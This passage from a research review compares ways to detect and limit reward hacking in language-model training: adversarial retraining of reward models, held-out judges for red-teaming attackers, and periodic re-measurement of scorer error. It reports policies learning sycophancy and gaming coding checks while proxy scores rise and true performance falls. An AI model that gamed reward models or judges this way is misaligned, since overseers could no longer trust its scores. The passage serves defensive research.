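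In the comparison with ARA, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs reduced both sycophancy and code gaming, although helpfulness also fell. ARA still did better, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to its continuous checking, because a policy can eventually get round a reward model that is retrained only once. But the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains, so the results show that the gate worked better than retraining without showing that it would withstand a policy that searched longer for exploits.

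A static test may not show the benefit of this kind of retraining. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with different amounts of adversarial training. The one with the most adversarial training had a higher held-out loss than the ordinary reward model but produced better policies. A developer who chose the reward model with the lowest loss would have rejected it.

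### Held-out judges

When an attacker is trained against one judge, a second judge that plays no part in the reward can reveal whether the attacker has learned to satisfy only the first. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that an attacker rewarded by a typical content-safety model may learn to elicit only one kind of failure, even if the safety model detects many. They trained their attacker with a language-model judge and written rubrics, then used separate detectors to evaluate its attacks on goals left out of training. For the training goals, they used a larger judge, which was less independent than the detectors because the same model had written the rubrics.

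The benefit of a second judge depends on how many errors it shares with the first. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, each judge accepts 90% of real successes and 2% of failures, and an attempt counts only if both judges accept it. If their errors are independent, 95% of the counted attempts are real successes. If the second judge accepts half of the first one's false positives, only 45% are. A different model is therefore not enough if it learned from the same data or follows the same rubric.

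The evidence for held-out judges is weaker than for relabelling. Jev rejected 81% of the known off-target wins, which shows that another judge can catch many errors, but not that it would stay accurate on what an attacker learns later. If the held-out judge were added to the reward, the attacker would be trained against it too. In the ARA comparison, averaging several reward models reduced sycophancy but still left it at 49.8%.

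### Re-measuring during training

Because a scorer's error rates can change as the policy changes, developers also need to measure them during the run. Lyu and colleagues counted only the increase in each exploit since the start, so that errors the judge already made on the original outputs didn't count as hacking. They checked 200 outputs at a time, for a total of about 6,000 in a full run. This was practical because each problem had a known answer, but the same schedule would be expensive with human labels.

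Small samples can also miss the start of an exploit. If a pattern makes up 1% of outputs, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. Developers would find such patterns sooner by checking high-scoring outputs separately, but they would still need a random sample to estimate how common the patterns are.

The right interval depends on how suddenly the score and the reference reward diverge. In Beigi and colleagues' ordinary PPO runs, the two tracked each other for a long time on sycophancy. On the coding task they diverged early and abruptly, and performance fell below its starting level while the score kept rising.
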